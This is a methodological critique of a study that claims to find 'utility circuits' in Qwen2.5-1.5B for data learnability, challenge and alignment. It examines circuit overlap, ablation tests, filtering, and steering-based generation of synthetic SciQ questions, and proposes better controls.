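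Lee and colleagues group the edges into three modules by depth and type. They then compare the share of each circuit's attribution that falls in each module with the average share across all six circuits.

| Module | Main parts | Enrichment (z-score) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical anchor | Early MLPs and early attention keys | EL2N-low +1.18, AUM-high +1.03 |
| Informative rerouting | Queries and keys in middle layers, deeper MLPs | EL2N-high +1.81, AUM-high −1.33 |
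| Target-aligned control | Attention keys at various depths, MLP 13 | GradAlign-high +1.73 |

In their interpretation, the canonical anchor is the default route for easy questions, while harder questions take a detour through the middle layers, where the model resolves ambiguity between answers. The third module is supposed to align an example's gradient with the validation objective.

These functions are guesses based on where the edges are. The third is especially doubtful, because a model answering a question has no access to the validation gradient. Edges in this module may well affect an example's gradient, but so do many other edges. MLP 13 is prominent in both the challenge and the alignment circuits, so its presence does little to distinguish them.

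The enrichment scores are less impressive than they look. A z-score is the difference from the average divided by the standard deviation, so it doesn't measure how large the difference is. If five circuits had 10 percent of their attribution in a module, the sixth would have a z-score of about 2.2, the highest possible with six circuits, whether its share were 11 percent or 60 percent. Lee and colleagues also derived the modules from the differences they saw between the circuits, so it isn't surprising that different circuits favour different modules. A fairer test would define the modules on half of the questions and measure enrichment on circuits from the other half.

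### How much the circuits overlap

The Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits ranges from 0.28 to 0.55. For two circuits of 250 edges with an overlap of J, the number of shared edges is 500J/(1 + J), which gives these values:

| | AUM-low | EL2N-high | EL2N-low | GradAlign-high | GradAlign-low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM-high | 131 | 136 | 178 | 121 | 157 |
| AUM-low | – | 122 | 135 | 110 | 153 |
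| EL2N-high | – | – | 136 | 132 | 133 |
| EL2N-low | – | – | – | 113 | 141 |
| GradAlign-high | – | – | – | – | 137 |

On average, two circuits share 136 of their 250 edges. Two random sets of this size would share an average of 250²/84,715 ≈ 0.74 edges, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.0015. The circuits therefore share roughly 150 to 240 times as many edges as expected by chance. This fits the idea that much of each circuit is used for answering multiple-choice questions in general.

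Lee and colleagues conclude that the six circuits are structurally distinct because their overlaps are below 1, the value for identical circuits. But repeated searches for the same circuit also give different results. The average overlap in Méloux and colleagues' resampling experiment was 0.56, about the same as the highest overlap among the six. Their circuits were much smaller and came from other tasks, so 0.56 may be too low an estimate for circuits of 250 edges averaged over 1,751 questions. Lee and colleagues could settle this by splitting one bucket in half and searching each half separately. The differences between the six circuits would be meaningful if the two halves gave circuits with an overlap of 0.9, but an overlap of 0.4 would suggest that the differences are mostly noise.

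The individual overlaps also give mixed evidence. The largest is between AUM-high and EL2N-low, which Lee and colleagues expected because questions with large margins have small errors. But AUM-low and EL2N-high share only 122 edges, fewer than average, even though the same reasoning predicts a large overlap because both buckets contain difficult questions. One possible reason is that many questions with large early errors become easy later in training, which would put them in EL2N-high but not AUM-low. Another is that the search gives less stable results on difficult questions.

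### How well the circuits separate high from low scores

Lee and colleagues also test whether a circuit responds differently to high-scoring and low-scoring questions. They measure a question's engagement with a circuit as

S(x) = Σ_e a_e(x) × c_e

where a_e(x) is a number for the activation on edge e, and c_e is the edge's attribution from the search. They then calculate the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random question from the high bucket has a higher S than a random question from the low bucket. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. They report it for the three circuits from high-scoring questions:

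| Circuit | AUM buckets | EL2N buckets | GradAlign buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUM-high | 0.648 | 0.354 | 0.457 |
| EL2N-high | 0.327 | 0.673 | 0.551 |
| GradAlign-high | 0.384 | 0.606 | 0.569 |

An AUC of 0.648 means the circuit puts about 65 out of 100 such pairs in the right order. These values are modest, especially since the test leaves out the middle 70 percent of questions, which should be the hardest to separate. Lee and colleagues don't mention using separate questions for the search and the test. With 1,751 questions in each bucket, the standard error is only about 0.01, so even 0.569 is unlikely to be due to chance.

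They point out that each circuit has the highest AUC in its own column, but an AUC below 0.5 is also informative because one can reverse the ranking. The EL2N-high circuit has an AUC of 0.327 on the AUM buckets, which becomes 0.673 when reversed, so it separates questions by learnability slightly better than the AUM-high circuit does. The AUM-high circuit separates the EL2N buckets (0.646 when reversed) about as well as it separates the AUM buckets. The GradAlign-high circuit does worse on its own buckets than on the EL2N buckets (0.606 when reversed) or the AUM buckets (0.616 when reversed).

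One would expect this pattern if all three circuits mainly respond to how easy a question is for the model. The GradAlign-high circuit may also contain a little information about alignment, but it outscores the EL2N-high circuit on the GradAlign buckets by only 0.018.

Lee and colleagues argue that a generic mechanism for reading logits would not separate the buckets for each score so consistently. But AUM and EL2N are both calculated from logits, so a mechanism that tracked the margin would separate the buckets for both scores, in opposite directions. The model's margin before fine-tuning would be a natural baseline for this test. If the margin separates the buckets better than the circuits do, engagement with a utility circuit may add no information beyond the model's confidence.

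## The ablation test of the utility circuits

Lee and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on an ablation test. They disable a circuit's 250 edges, recompute the scores and check how much of the original scoring remains.

For AUM and EL2N, they fine-tuned the model again with the edges held at zero throughout and collected the scores during that run. For GradAlign, they disabled the edges in a forward and backward pass at the original checkpoint, with no further training. As a control, they repeated each test with 250 random edges.

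They then looked at the questions in the high and low buckets. Besides the correlation between the old and new scores, they report how much of the gap between the buckets disappears:

gap reduction = 1 − |G_ablated| / |G_full|

where G is the average score in the high bucket minus the average in the low one. At 100 percent, both buckets have the same average after the ablation. A negative value means that the gap grew. The last two columns of the table give the average absolute change in a question's score.

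| Edges removed | Correlation with original scores | Gap reduction | Change, high-scoring questions | Change, low-scoring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM-high circuit | −0.007 | 99.98% | 10.684 | 3.399 |
| AUM-low circuit | −0.173 | 98.05% | 11.065 | 3.628 |
| Random, scored by AUM | 0.940 | 26.58% | 1.240 | 1.102 |
| EL2N-high circuit | 0.024 | 99.53% | 0.404 | 0.870 |
| EL2N-low circuit | 0.003 | 99.58% | 0.404 | 0.869 |
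| Random, scored by EL2N | 0.898 | 15.95% | 0.157 | 0.003 |
| GradAlign-high circuit | −0.046 | −23.70% | 0.174 | 0.092 |
| GradAlign-low circuit | 0.091 | 19.85% | 0.122 | 0.093 |
| Random, scored by GradAlign | 0.916 | −61.92% | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Removing the circuits makes the new scores almost unrelated to the old ones, whereas removing the random edges leaves a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94. The difference is far too large to be an accident of one training run, although Lee and colleagues give only one result per condition and no spread over random seeds. They also don't report a second run with nothing removed, which would show how much the scores vary without any ablation.

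It is unclear how they disabled the edges for GradAlign. According to a footnote, they used mean ablation because setting this circuit to zero can make the whole signal collapse. According to the appendix, they replaced the activations with zero for all three scores and for the random edges. If they used the mean for the circuits and zero for the random edges, the two results are not directly comparable. And if zero ablation can destroy the GradAlign signal indiscriminately, it might do the same to AUM and EL2N.

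### The unstable gap for GradAlign

Removing the GradAlign-high circuit widened the gap for GradAlign by 24 percent, and removing random edges widened it by 62 percent but barely changed the ranking. Lee and colleagues reply that the original gap was only 0.00485, so tiny changes have a large effect on the ratio. They attribute the small gap to GradAlign being computed at a single checkpoint, whereas AUM builds up over a run. They therefore prefer to use the correlation and the average absolute change.

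They are right about the ratio. The 62 percent increase after random ablation is a change in the gap from 0.00485 to about 0.00785. But the average absolute change is hard to interpret too. Removing the GradAlign-high circuit moved scores by 0.133 on average, which is 27 times the original gap, so the ablation did more than shrink the differences between questions. One would expect this if the damaged model makes large errors on both the training question and the validation set, because both gradients in the inner product then become longer.

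### Drops that are not drops

Lee and colleagues also report a "score drop" for each circuit, which they define as a signed average over both buckets:

S_drop = average of [ q_full(x) − q_ablated(x) ]

Here q_full(x) and q_ablated(x) are the scores of question x before and after the ablation. The reported values don't fit this formula. For the EL2N-high circuit, the paper reports a drop of 0.637, and its appendix gives the same number as the average absolute change.

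The difference matters because EL2N can't be negative. The questions in the low bucket presumably started close to zero, so their change of 0.870 must have been a rise. Even if EL2N fell for every question in the high bucket, the average across the two buckets would still have risen by (0.870 − 0.404)/2 = 0.233. Removing the circuit therefore raised the average EL2N, so the model's errors got larger.

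For AUM, scores probably fell in both buckets, in which case the signed and absolute averages agree. If high-scoring questions fell by 10.684 and low-scoring ones by 3.399, the gap between them shrank by 7.285, which was almost all of it. The results for the AUM-low circuit imply nearly the same original gap. Ablating that circuit shrank the gap by 11.065 − 3.628 = 7.437, and the negative correlation suggests that the gap ended slightly reversed, so the original gap was 7.437/1.0195, or 7.295.

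### Bottleneck or broken model

Lee and colleagues conclude that the circuits are "causal bottlenecks" for assigning scores and ranking questions. On this reading, the 250 edges carry the information about which questions are more learnable or challenging, so the scores lose their order when those edges are removed. The random control gives this some support, since it rules out the possibility that removing any 250 edges would have the same effect.

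The ablation may simply have destroyed the model's ability to answer, which would disrupt AUM and EL2N even if the ablated edges had no specific role in learnability or challenge. The random control doesn't rule this out, because the circuits, unlike most random sets, include the main route from the input through the early MLPs to the logits.

Removing a very small part of a model can destroy its ability to answer questions. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a few weights to zero lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy on the easy ARC questions from 60.6 to 27.0 percent, which is close to guessing. But setting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B to zero did no harm, so one can't assume that this model is equally fragile.

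The EL2N results allow a closer comparison of the two explanations. A uniform guess over four letters gives an EL2N of 0.866. If the low-EL2N questions started at about zero and the ablated model was guessing, their scores should have risen by about 0.866. They rose by 0.870 without the EL2N-high circuit and by 0.869 without the EL2N-low circuit.

The high-EL2N questions also fit. The ablation cut the gap between the two buckets' averages by more than 99.5 percent. Since EL2N never exceeds 1.414, the remaining gap was less than 0.007, so both averages were about 0.87. If every question had moved to 0.866, a high-scoring question could have moved by at most 1.414 − 0.866 = 0.548, and the reported average change of 0.404 is within that limit.

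Lee and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that they computed EL2N from the probabilities of the four letters alone. If they used the whole vocabulary, a model that spread its probability thinly would have an EL2N of about 1. The second is that the low-EL2N questions had scores close to zero in the original run. This is likely, because these questions had the lowest 15 percent of scores, and removing random edges changed their scores by only 0.003.

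An average of 0.87 is also possible without uniform guessing. A model that ignored the question and always gave A a probability of 0.4 and the other letters 0.2 each would still be unable to answer, and it would average 0.877 if the right answers were spread evenly over the letters. But a model that was always fully confident and right 38.5 percent of the time would average 0.870 and would have kept some ability. To match the results, it would need to be equally accurate on formerly easy and formerly hard questions. Guessing is the simpler explanation, especially since ablating two different circuits gave almost exactly the same average.

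AUM provides a further check. If the ablated models were guessing, their margins would be close to zero or slightly below, so the original averages should have been roughly 10.7 in the high bucket and 3.4 in the low one. Lee and colleagues don't report these averages, or the accuracy of the ablated models. An accuracy near 25 percent would more or less confirm the rival explanation, and one near the full model's would rule it out.

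If the ablated models were guessing, an experimenter could still look for a specific effect by multiplying the activations on the 250 edges by 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5 instead of by zero, and fine-tuning the model each time. If the AUM ranking broke down while accuracy was still high, the edges would influence learnability beyond their role in answering. There would be no reason to think so if both declined together.

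### The same damage from opposite circuits

The ablation results don't fit how Lee and colleagues interpret the two circuits, with EL2N-low as the default route for easy questions and EL2N-high as a detour for difficult ones. If they were right, removing the EL2N-high circuit should mainly affect difficult questions. Removing it changed the scores of the easiest questions by 0.870 and those of the difficult questions by 0.404. Removing the EL2N-low circuit had almost the same effect, with changes of 0.869 and 0.404.

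The two AUM circuits also have similar effects. High-scoring questions moved by 10.7 without the AUM-high circuit and by 11.1 without the AUM-low circuit.

A likely reason is that the circuits share many edges. The EL2N-high and EL2N-low circuits have 250 edges each, of which 136 are shared and 114 are unique to each circuit. Removing the shared edges might cause all the damage. Removing only those 136 edges, and separately only the 114 unique to each circuit, would show whether the unique edges affect the scores.

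Rai and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the six utility circuits are separate mechanisms. They searched for circuits on different versions of the same task and found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. The utility circuits overlap by 0.28 to 0.55, about as much as circuits for variants of a single task. The comparison is rough, because Rai and colleagues kept 5 percent of the edges and Lee and colleagues kept only 0.3 percent.

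### The missing cross-axis test

Lee and colleagues removed each circuit and measured the effect only on the score it came from. They don't report what removing an AUM circuit does to EL2N or GradAlign. Their only comparison across scores is the engagement test, which involves no intervention. The table shows the correlations for the three high circuits, with dashes for missing values.

| Edges removed | AUM | EL2N | GradAlign | Accuracy |
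|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM-high circuit | −0.007 | – | – | – |
| EL2N-high circuit | – | 0.024 | – | – |
| GradAlign-high circuit | – | – | −0.046 | – |
| Random edges | 0.940 | 0.898 | 0.916 | – |

The six missing correlations between circuits and scores could turn out in several ways:

- If all six are near zero and accuracy falls to about 25 percent, the three circuits are probably parts of the machinery for answering questions.
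- If all six are near zero but accuracy stays high, the circuits affect how the model distinguishes between questions. They would have a common effect on utility, but the division into learnability, challenge and alignment would have no basis in the circuits.
- If the AUM and EL2N circuits each disrupt both AUM and EL2N but leave GradAlign intact, and the GradAlign circuit does the reverse, there are probably two mechanisms. One would affect the margin and the other the agreement between gradients.
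- If one score breaks down whichever circuit is missing, while the others break down only without their own, that score may simply be fragile.
- If all six stay near 0.9 and accuracy stays high, each circuit has a specific effect on its own score. This would be strong evidence for three utility circuits.

The last result is unlikely for AUM and EL2N because both depend on the margin. A more realistic goal is a double dissociation between GradAlign and either of them, preferably with control edges matched for layer and attribution.

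Part of this test would take almost no extra compute. The run without the AUM-high circuit produced logits for every question at every recorded step, and those logits are enough to calculate EL2N and accuracy. The run without the EL2N-high circuit likewise has the information needed to calculate AUM, if it continued for all five epochs. Only measuring the effects of the GradAlign circuit on AUM and EL2N would require a new training run.

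*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between tasks, measuring how much performance on a task drops when its own circuit is removed and when other tasks' circuits are removed. For circuits made of whole components, the damage was about the same in most cases once the circuits contained at least 5 percent of the components. Smaller circuits were somewhat more specific, and at 1 percent, the addition circuit was specific to its task in most of the models. In the Gemma-2 models, EAP-IG even selected identical components for Boolean logic and for identifying indirect objects. If circuits for such different tasks are often interchangeable in this way, circuits for three scores on the same questions should be tested before they are assumed to be specific.

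### Clamping activations during training

Keeping edges disabled for a whole training run is still a better test of AUM than disabling them afterwards. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) explains why. Researchers often study how a circuit forms by ablating components at saved checkpoints of an ordinary run. This shows what the network needs at each checkpoint, but it is only correlational evidence about learning because it doesn't show whether the growth of one component drives the growth of the others.

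Their alternative is clamping, which fixes some activations at chosen values during every step of training while the rest of the network learns. They illustrate the difference with a toy model in which three parts multiply together. In a version with single numbers, the model has to learn a × b × c = 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The size of the gradient for a is

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient for a is about 0.01, so a hardly changes at first. Clamping b and c at 1 throughout training raises the gradient to 0.9, and a improves immediately. In the ordinary run, all three numbers stay small for a long time and then rise together. Setting b and c to 1 only when measuring the loss at each checkpoint doesn't change this, because a was still trained alongside small values of b and c. Measured this way, a would appear to be learned suddenly, although it is learned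 smoothly when b and c are clamped throughout training.

Singh and colleagues applied clamping to small networks with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each input contains two pictures of written characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network has to give that character's label. Labels change from one input to the next, so the network has to look up the answer in the input. It first learns to pick one of the two labels at random. Its accuracy later rises quickly to 99.99 percent as induction heads form in the second layer.

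Ablating the strongest head in the trained network lowered accuracy by about one point, and ablating any other single head had almost no effect. The network was about 98 percent accurate with either the strongest head alone or the other seven together. When Singh and colleagues instead ablated all but one second-layer head throughout training, each of the eight heads learned the task, though more slowly. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but are not necessary for it.

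Lee and colleagues' model apparently formed no such replacement for its missing edges. The gap in AUM, which covers all five epochs, almost closed even though 99.7 percent of the edges remained. Fine-tuning may have been too short for a new route to form, or the 250 missing edges may have included some that no others can replace.

Singh and colleagues also clamped parts of the mechanism to perfect behaviour instead of removing them. When they supplied perfect matching between the repeated character and its earlier copy, the network only had to learn to copy the label, and the loss fell smoothly. When they supplied perfect copying, a short plateau and a sudden drop remained, but both mostly disappeared once they also supplied the output of the first layer. They conclude that three interacting parts probably cause the sudden improvement: the first layer's copying of information from the previous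 token, the matching in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output.

More classes of characters made the networks slower to learn the matching but not the copying, while more labels made them slower to learn the copying but not the matching. Each of these properties of the training data therefore affected a different part of the network. The networks could still learn the task under every clamp.

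It would be hard to copy this design for utility circuits. Singh and colleagues used tiny networks and knew what perfect matching or copying should look like, whereas nobody knows the ideal activations for a challenge circuit. But one could record the original model's activations on the 250 edges for each question, then clamp the edges to those values during fine-tuning. The model would still start with its usual ability to answer. If this changed the AUM ranking much more than clamping matched edges did, it would be better evidence that the circuit affects learnability.

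### Circuits that change during fine-tuning

A circuit can also change during the training run that the experimenter wants to explain. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG to find circuits at successive checkpoints while models learned five kinds of mathematical task. They kept 5 percent of the edges and used separate examples for fine-tuning and for the circuit search. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy on one addition and subtraction task rose from 18 percent to about 80 percent. The circuits' faithfulness stayed above 70 percent, even before the model could do the tasks well.

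The rate of change for edges is the number that entered or left the circuit between neighbouring checkpoints, divided by the number in the first circuit and averaged over the run. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and the changes over three intervals are 300, 200 and 100, the rate is 20 percent. The rate for nodes is calculated the same way. On the three tasks for which the rates were compared most closely, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, partly because a node by definition can stay in a circuit while most of its edges change. The changes became smaller as training went on.

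The added and deleted edges were mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. The six utility circuits also differ mainly in the middle layers. So the parts that are supposed to distinguish learnability, challenge and alignment may be the most likely to change during fine-tuning.

There is evidence that the location of the measured change is meaningful, although some of the change may be noise in the search. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and gave larger matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent when they chose the five layers at random. This result supports the choice of layers, but it is not evidence for any particular edge.

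They contrast their findings with those of earlier studies, including one by Prakash and colleagues in 2024, in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits or added components to them. They suggest that those models could already do the tasks, so there was less to reorganise. The model of Lee and colleagues is an intermediate case, since it could answer many of the SciQ questions before fine-tuning.

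Other comparisons suggest that the amount of change varies widely. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) examines circuits for bias towards the speaker's own group, before and after fine-tuning on Shakespeare. Of the top 300 edges, GPT-2 small kept 92 percent and Llama-2 only 2 percent. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how numbers in a prompt influence a model's answers, finds that base models and their instruction-tuned versions share about 65 percent of their top edges. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), base and instruction-tuned models shared only 8 to 29 percent of their circuit neurons, although the neurons remained concentrated in the same layers.

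The timing of Lee and colleagues' search therefore matters, but they don't state it. If they searched before fine-tuning, some of the edges they held at zero may have become unimportant later in the run. If they searched afterwards, they may have disabled, from the first step, edges that the model would have relied on only towards the end. EL2N comes from the first two epochs and AUM from all five, so a single checkpoint may not suit both. Searching at several checkpoints would show which edges stay important throughout. The other edges could then be disabled only during the epochs in which they appear in the circuit.

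## Filtering and generating data with the utility circuits

Holding 250 edges at zero may have left the model unable to answer any question, so the ablation test can't show that the circuits affect utility specifically. Lee and colleagues also used the circuits to choose training questions and to steer the model while it wrote new ones, both of which keep the model working. If the circuits control learnability, challenge and alignment, both uses should change the data in predictable ways. For example, using the circuit for high challenge should yield harder questions than using the circuit for low challenge.

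### Filtering SciQ by circuit score

The filter uses the same engagement score as the earlier test on the high and low buckets, a sum of the activations on a circuit's edges weighted by their attributions. Lee and colleagues ranked SciQ's training questions by the high circuit's score, by the low circuit's score, and by the difference between the two. For each ranking, they kept the highest-scoring 30 percent, about 3,500 questions, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them for three epochs. The table gives accuracy on SciQ's test questions in percent.

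| Training questions | AUM | EL2N | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30%, high circuit | 85.8 | 86.7 | 86.6 |
| Top 30%, low circuit | 84.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Top 30%, high minus low | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| Top 30%, raw utility score | 82.3 | 85.1 | 66.2 |
| Random 30% | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| All questions | 87.4 | 87.6 | 87.4 |

The best selection scored 87.7, slightly above the full dataset. But random selection doesn't use a utility score, so the three random results are repeats of one procedure, and they range from 84.0 to 85.8. They average 85.0, while the nine circuit-based selections average 86.3. This is modest evidence that selecting questions by their engagement with the circuits works better than selecting them at random.

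The differences among the nine selections could easily be noise. The random results have a standard deviation of about 0.9. If all nine selections were equally good, with a true average of 86.3 and the same spread, the best would reach, on average, about 87.7.

Opposite circuits also selected almost equally useful data. The EL2N-low circuit gave 87.0 and the EL2N-high circuit 86.7, although one is supposed to respond to easy questions and the other to difficult ones. Lee and colleagues write that the difference between the two scores consistently works better than either score alone, but for EL2N it gave the worst result of the three. The two EL2N circuits share more than half of their edges, so they may have selected many of the same questions. Filtering by engagement with random edges, or by question length, would show whether the utility circuits matter here.

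Selection by the raw GradAlign score gave 66.2, far worse than random selection. Lee and colleagues conclude that the circuits preserve useful information that the raw score misses. However, if a circuit produced the GradAlign score, it should rank questions much as the score does, and training on its selection should give a similarly poor result. The 21-point gap is therefore evidence that the circuit score measures something else. This fits the earlier finding that the GradAlign-high circuit barely separated the GradAlign buckets.

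### Two ways to steer the generator

To generate new data, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 5,000 SciQ questions one at a time and asked it to write a new science question in a similar domain for each, with four options, an answer and a rationale. They kept the instructions the same and did not mention a target difficulty, so that only the changes inside the model would determine what kind of question it wrote.

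The first kind of change is activation addition. For a component m and a circuit c, the steering vector is the difference between the average activation on high-scoring and low-scoring questions:

u_c = mean of h(x) over the high group − mean of h(x) over the low group

At each step of writing, the component's activation h changes to

h + Σ_c λ_c u_c

where the sum covers every circuit that has m among its targets, and λ_c sets the strength. If the averages are (2, 1) for the high group and (1, 3) for the low group, u_c is (1, −2), and a strength of 0.4 adds (0.4, −0.8). A negative strength pushes the other way.

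The circuit determines only which components to change. The direction of the change comes from the group averages, which one could compute at any component, even one outside the circuit. If high-EL2N questions were more often about physics, the vector would partly represent physics. The change also applies to a whole component, such as MLP 1, so it affects every edge that leaves that component, not just those in the circuit.

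The second kind of change is attention steering, which Lee and colleagues apply to a few of the heads. If A is a head's attention score from the current position t to position j, before the softmax, the new score is

A / τ(s) + s × M(t, j)

Here s is the strength, M favours the beginning of the text and the words just before the current position, and τ controls how sharp or diffuse the head's attention is. Suppose two positions have equal scores, so each gets half the attention. With s = 0.28, τ = 1, and M equal to 1 for the first position and 0 for the second, the first position's share rises to 57 percent. Information about utility enters this formula only through the choice of heads and strengths.

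### Three pools of questions

Lee and colleagues made a learnable, a challenging and an aligned pool, each with its own strengths for activation addition:

| Pool | AUM-high | AUM-low | EL2N-high | EL2N-low | GradAlign-high | GradAlign-low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | +0.40 | −0.25 | −0.35 | +0.47 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Challenging | −0.37 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.36 | −0.30 |
| Aligned | +0.22 | −0.14 | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.45 | −0.28 |

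Each pool adjusts five or six circuits at once. The challenging pool amplifies GradAlign-high almost as strongly as EL2N-high, so one can't attribute a change in that pool to the challenge circuit alone. The circuits also share components. MLPs 1 and 2 and six heads in layer 0 belong to the AUM-high, EL2N-low and GradAlign-low targets, and MLP 13 belongs to both EL2N-high and GradAlign-high.

Some details of the procedure are unclear. The signs in the table make sense only if the low circuits use the reversed difference (low group minus high group), but the published formula does not include this reversal. The EL2N-high circuit has an attention-steering strength, but none of its heads are listed as targets.

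For each source question, the model wrote four candidates, and a selection step kept two, which left 10,000 questions per pool. After discarding badly formatted candidates, this step computes a support score for each of the others:

support = ℓ_steered − ℓ_unsteered

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the candidate. A candidate with −1.2 under steering and −1.5 without it has a support of 0.3. The selection therefore uses the circuits a second time.

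Lee and colleagues also use these support scores to check that the pools match their intended profiles. They subtract a question's support under the learnable settings from its support under the challenging ones, and find higher values in the challenging pool. This check is close to circular, because text sampled from any distribution P is on average at least as probable under P as under another distribution Q. The average of log P − log Q is the KL divergence, which can't be negative. Steering with random vectors would also tend to produce text with positive support under those vectors, and selecting for support strengthens the effect.

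### Whether the questions had the intended scores

A better check is to compute the original utility scores on the generated questions. Lee and colleagues report that the challenging pool had the highest EL2N and a negative average AUM, and that the aligned pool scored much higher on GradAlign than questions generated by prompting for instructive examples. These results match the prediction and are the most direct evidence that steering affects utility.

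But wrong answer keys can also produce a high EL2N with a negative AUM, just as wrong labels do in image datasets. The generator writes its own keys, and it got many SciQ questions wrong before fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues don't report how many generated keys are correct, so the challenging pool may contain harder questions, more wrong keys, or both.

One of their baselines makes this concern more serious. They trained a student model on SciQ mixed with questions that were written under ordinary prompts and filtered by EL2N. The student scored 65.0 percent on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, compared with 73.8 percent for prompted questions without the filter. If the filter favoured high EL2N, it may have selected questions with wrong answer keys. The result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9.

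In another test, Lee and colleagues set the strengths for one utility score's circuits to zero and kept the others. Leaving out the AUM circuits mainly reduced the generated questions' diversity and their coverage of SciQ's topics. Leaving out the GradAlign circuits lowered a proxy model's accuracy and margin on the questions. The two sets of circuits apparently affect the text differently, but not in the ways their names suggest. Since AUM is an average margin, one would expect its circuits to have the clearest effect on how confidently the proxy model answers.

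### Accuracy after training on generated questions

To test whether the generated questions are useful, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller student, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on mixtures of SciQ and generated questions. In the prompting baseline, they asked the generator for easier, harder or more instructive questions without changing any activations. The table shows accuracy in percent with standard deviations, and the calibration error, which is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

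| Generated questions | SciQ | ARC-Easy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 83.87 ± 0.38 | 73.79 ± 0.21 | 0.077 |
| Prompting, filtered by AUM | 84.10 ± 0.79 | 76.01 ± 0.99 | 0.053 |
| Random-circuit steering | 83.93 ± 0.50 | 74.26 ± 0.84 | 0.040 |
| Circuit steering, equal shares of the pools | 84.77 ± 0.38 | 76.09 ± 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Circuit steering, scheduled | 85.20 ± 0.56 | 76.15 ± 0.30 | 0.057 |

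The comparison with random-circuit steering is the most important test of the causal claim. On SciQ, steering the utility circuits scored 0.84 points higher than steering random circuits. Lee and colleagues don't state the number of runs, but the averages are consistent with three per condition. If there were three, the standard error of the difference is about 0.36, and a gap this large would arise by chance a little less than one time in ten. The advantage on ARC-Easy is larger, at 1.83 points, and supports the claim somewhat better. However, filtering prompted questions by AUM did almost as well on ARC-Easy without using any circuit, and random-circuit steering gave the best calibration.

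It is also unclear how Lee and colleagues built the random circuit, or whether they tried more than one. The utility targets include early MLPs that much of the model's information passes through. A random circuit may contain less central components, and steering those may change the text less. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) steers models with language vectors and, as a control, averages over four random vectors with the same norm as the language vector. A similar control here would also match the components' layers and types.

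The generated questions may be useful because they are more varied. By Lee and colleagues' measures, the steered pools were more diverse than the prompted ones, especially in the gradients they produced. But the prompts also differed, since only the baseline asked for a question that was easier, harder or more instructive. Steering also doesn't always increase diversity. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steers models that write in low-resource languages. When the prompt included example texts, steering reduced one measure of diversity for Gemma 2 27B and raised it for Gemma 2 9B.

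### Steering without selection

Lee and colleagues also tested steering and selection separately, with equal shares of the three pools. The table gives accuracy on SciQ:

| | Random choice of candidates | Selection by support |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.80 ± 0.46 | 82.27 ± 0.97 |
| Steering | 83.10 ± 0.17 | 84.77 ± 0.38 |

Steering alone raised the score by 0.30 points and selection alone lowered it by 0.53, both within the spread of the runs. Together they raised it by 1.97. Lee and colleagues suggest that steering produces better candidates and selection removes the weak ones. The figures fit this explanation, but steering without selection did worse than ordinary prompting (83.87), so there is only weak evidence that steering itself produces better candidates.

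If random-circuit steering went through the same selection, it achieved 1.13 of the 1.97 points, so more than half of the improvement would come from disturbing the generator, regardless of location, and selecting among the results.

### The order of training

The scheduled version, SAMS (Stage-Aware Mechanistic Scheduling), changes the mixture of generated questions during training. In the first third, 60 percent are learnable, 15 percent challenging and 25 percent aligned. The shares become 25, 45 and 30 percent in the second third, and 10, 60 and 30 percent in the last. Lee and colleagues reason that a model needs stable examples first and can use difficult ones later.

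SAMS scored 85.20 on SciQ, compared with 84.83 ± 0.38 for the reversed order and 84.77 for equal shares throughout. Reversing the order keeps the overall mixture the same, so comparing those two scores isolates the effect of order. The difference of 0.37 is smaller than the spread of either result. A conventional curriculum, which sorts questions from easy to hard by their margin, scored only 82.63 ± 0.23 with the same pools. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance isn't very sensitive to the exact schedule. These results provide little evidence that matching utility to the stage of training helps.

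### SciQ alone and other students

Training on SciQ alone gave 83.4 percent accuracy on SciQ and 76.2 percent on ARC-Easy. In the main comparison, where SciQ questions made up 50 to 70 percent of the data, every mixture with generated data scored lower on ARC-Easy, with circuit steering at 73.5 to 74.9 percent and prompting at 72.1 to 72.9. In later experiments SAMS scored 76.15 percent, about the same as SciQ alone, and Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference from the main comparison. At best, the steered questions improved accuracy on SciQ without reducing it on ARC-Easy.

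Calibration improved with every kind of generated data. Training on SciQ alone gave a calibration error of 0.157, compared with 0.070 to 0.093 for mixtures with prompted data and 0.055 to 0.084 for mixtures with steered data. The student probably becomes less overconfident because it trains on each SciQ question fewer times when generated questions take up part of the training.

The same pools worked for students from other model families. Gemma-3-1B-it scored 85.75 on SciQ when trained with SAMS and 84.70 when trained with SciQ alone, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 88.15 and 87.90. SAMS beat the prompted mixtures on both test sets for both students, but SciQ alone was slightly better on ARC-Easy. The spreads are consistent with only two runs per condition.

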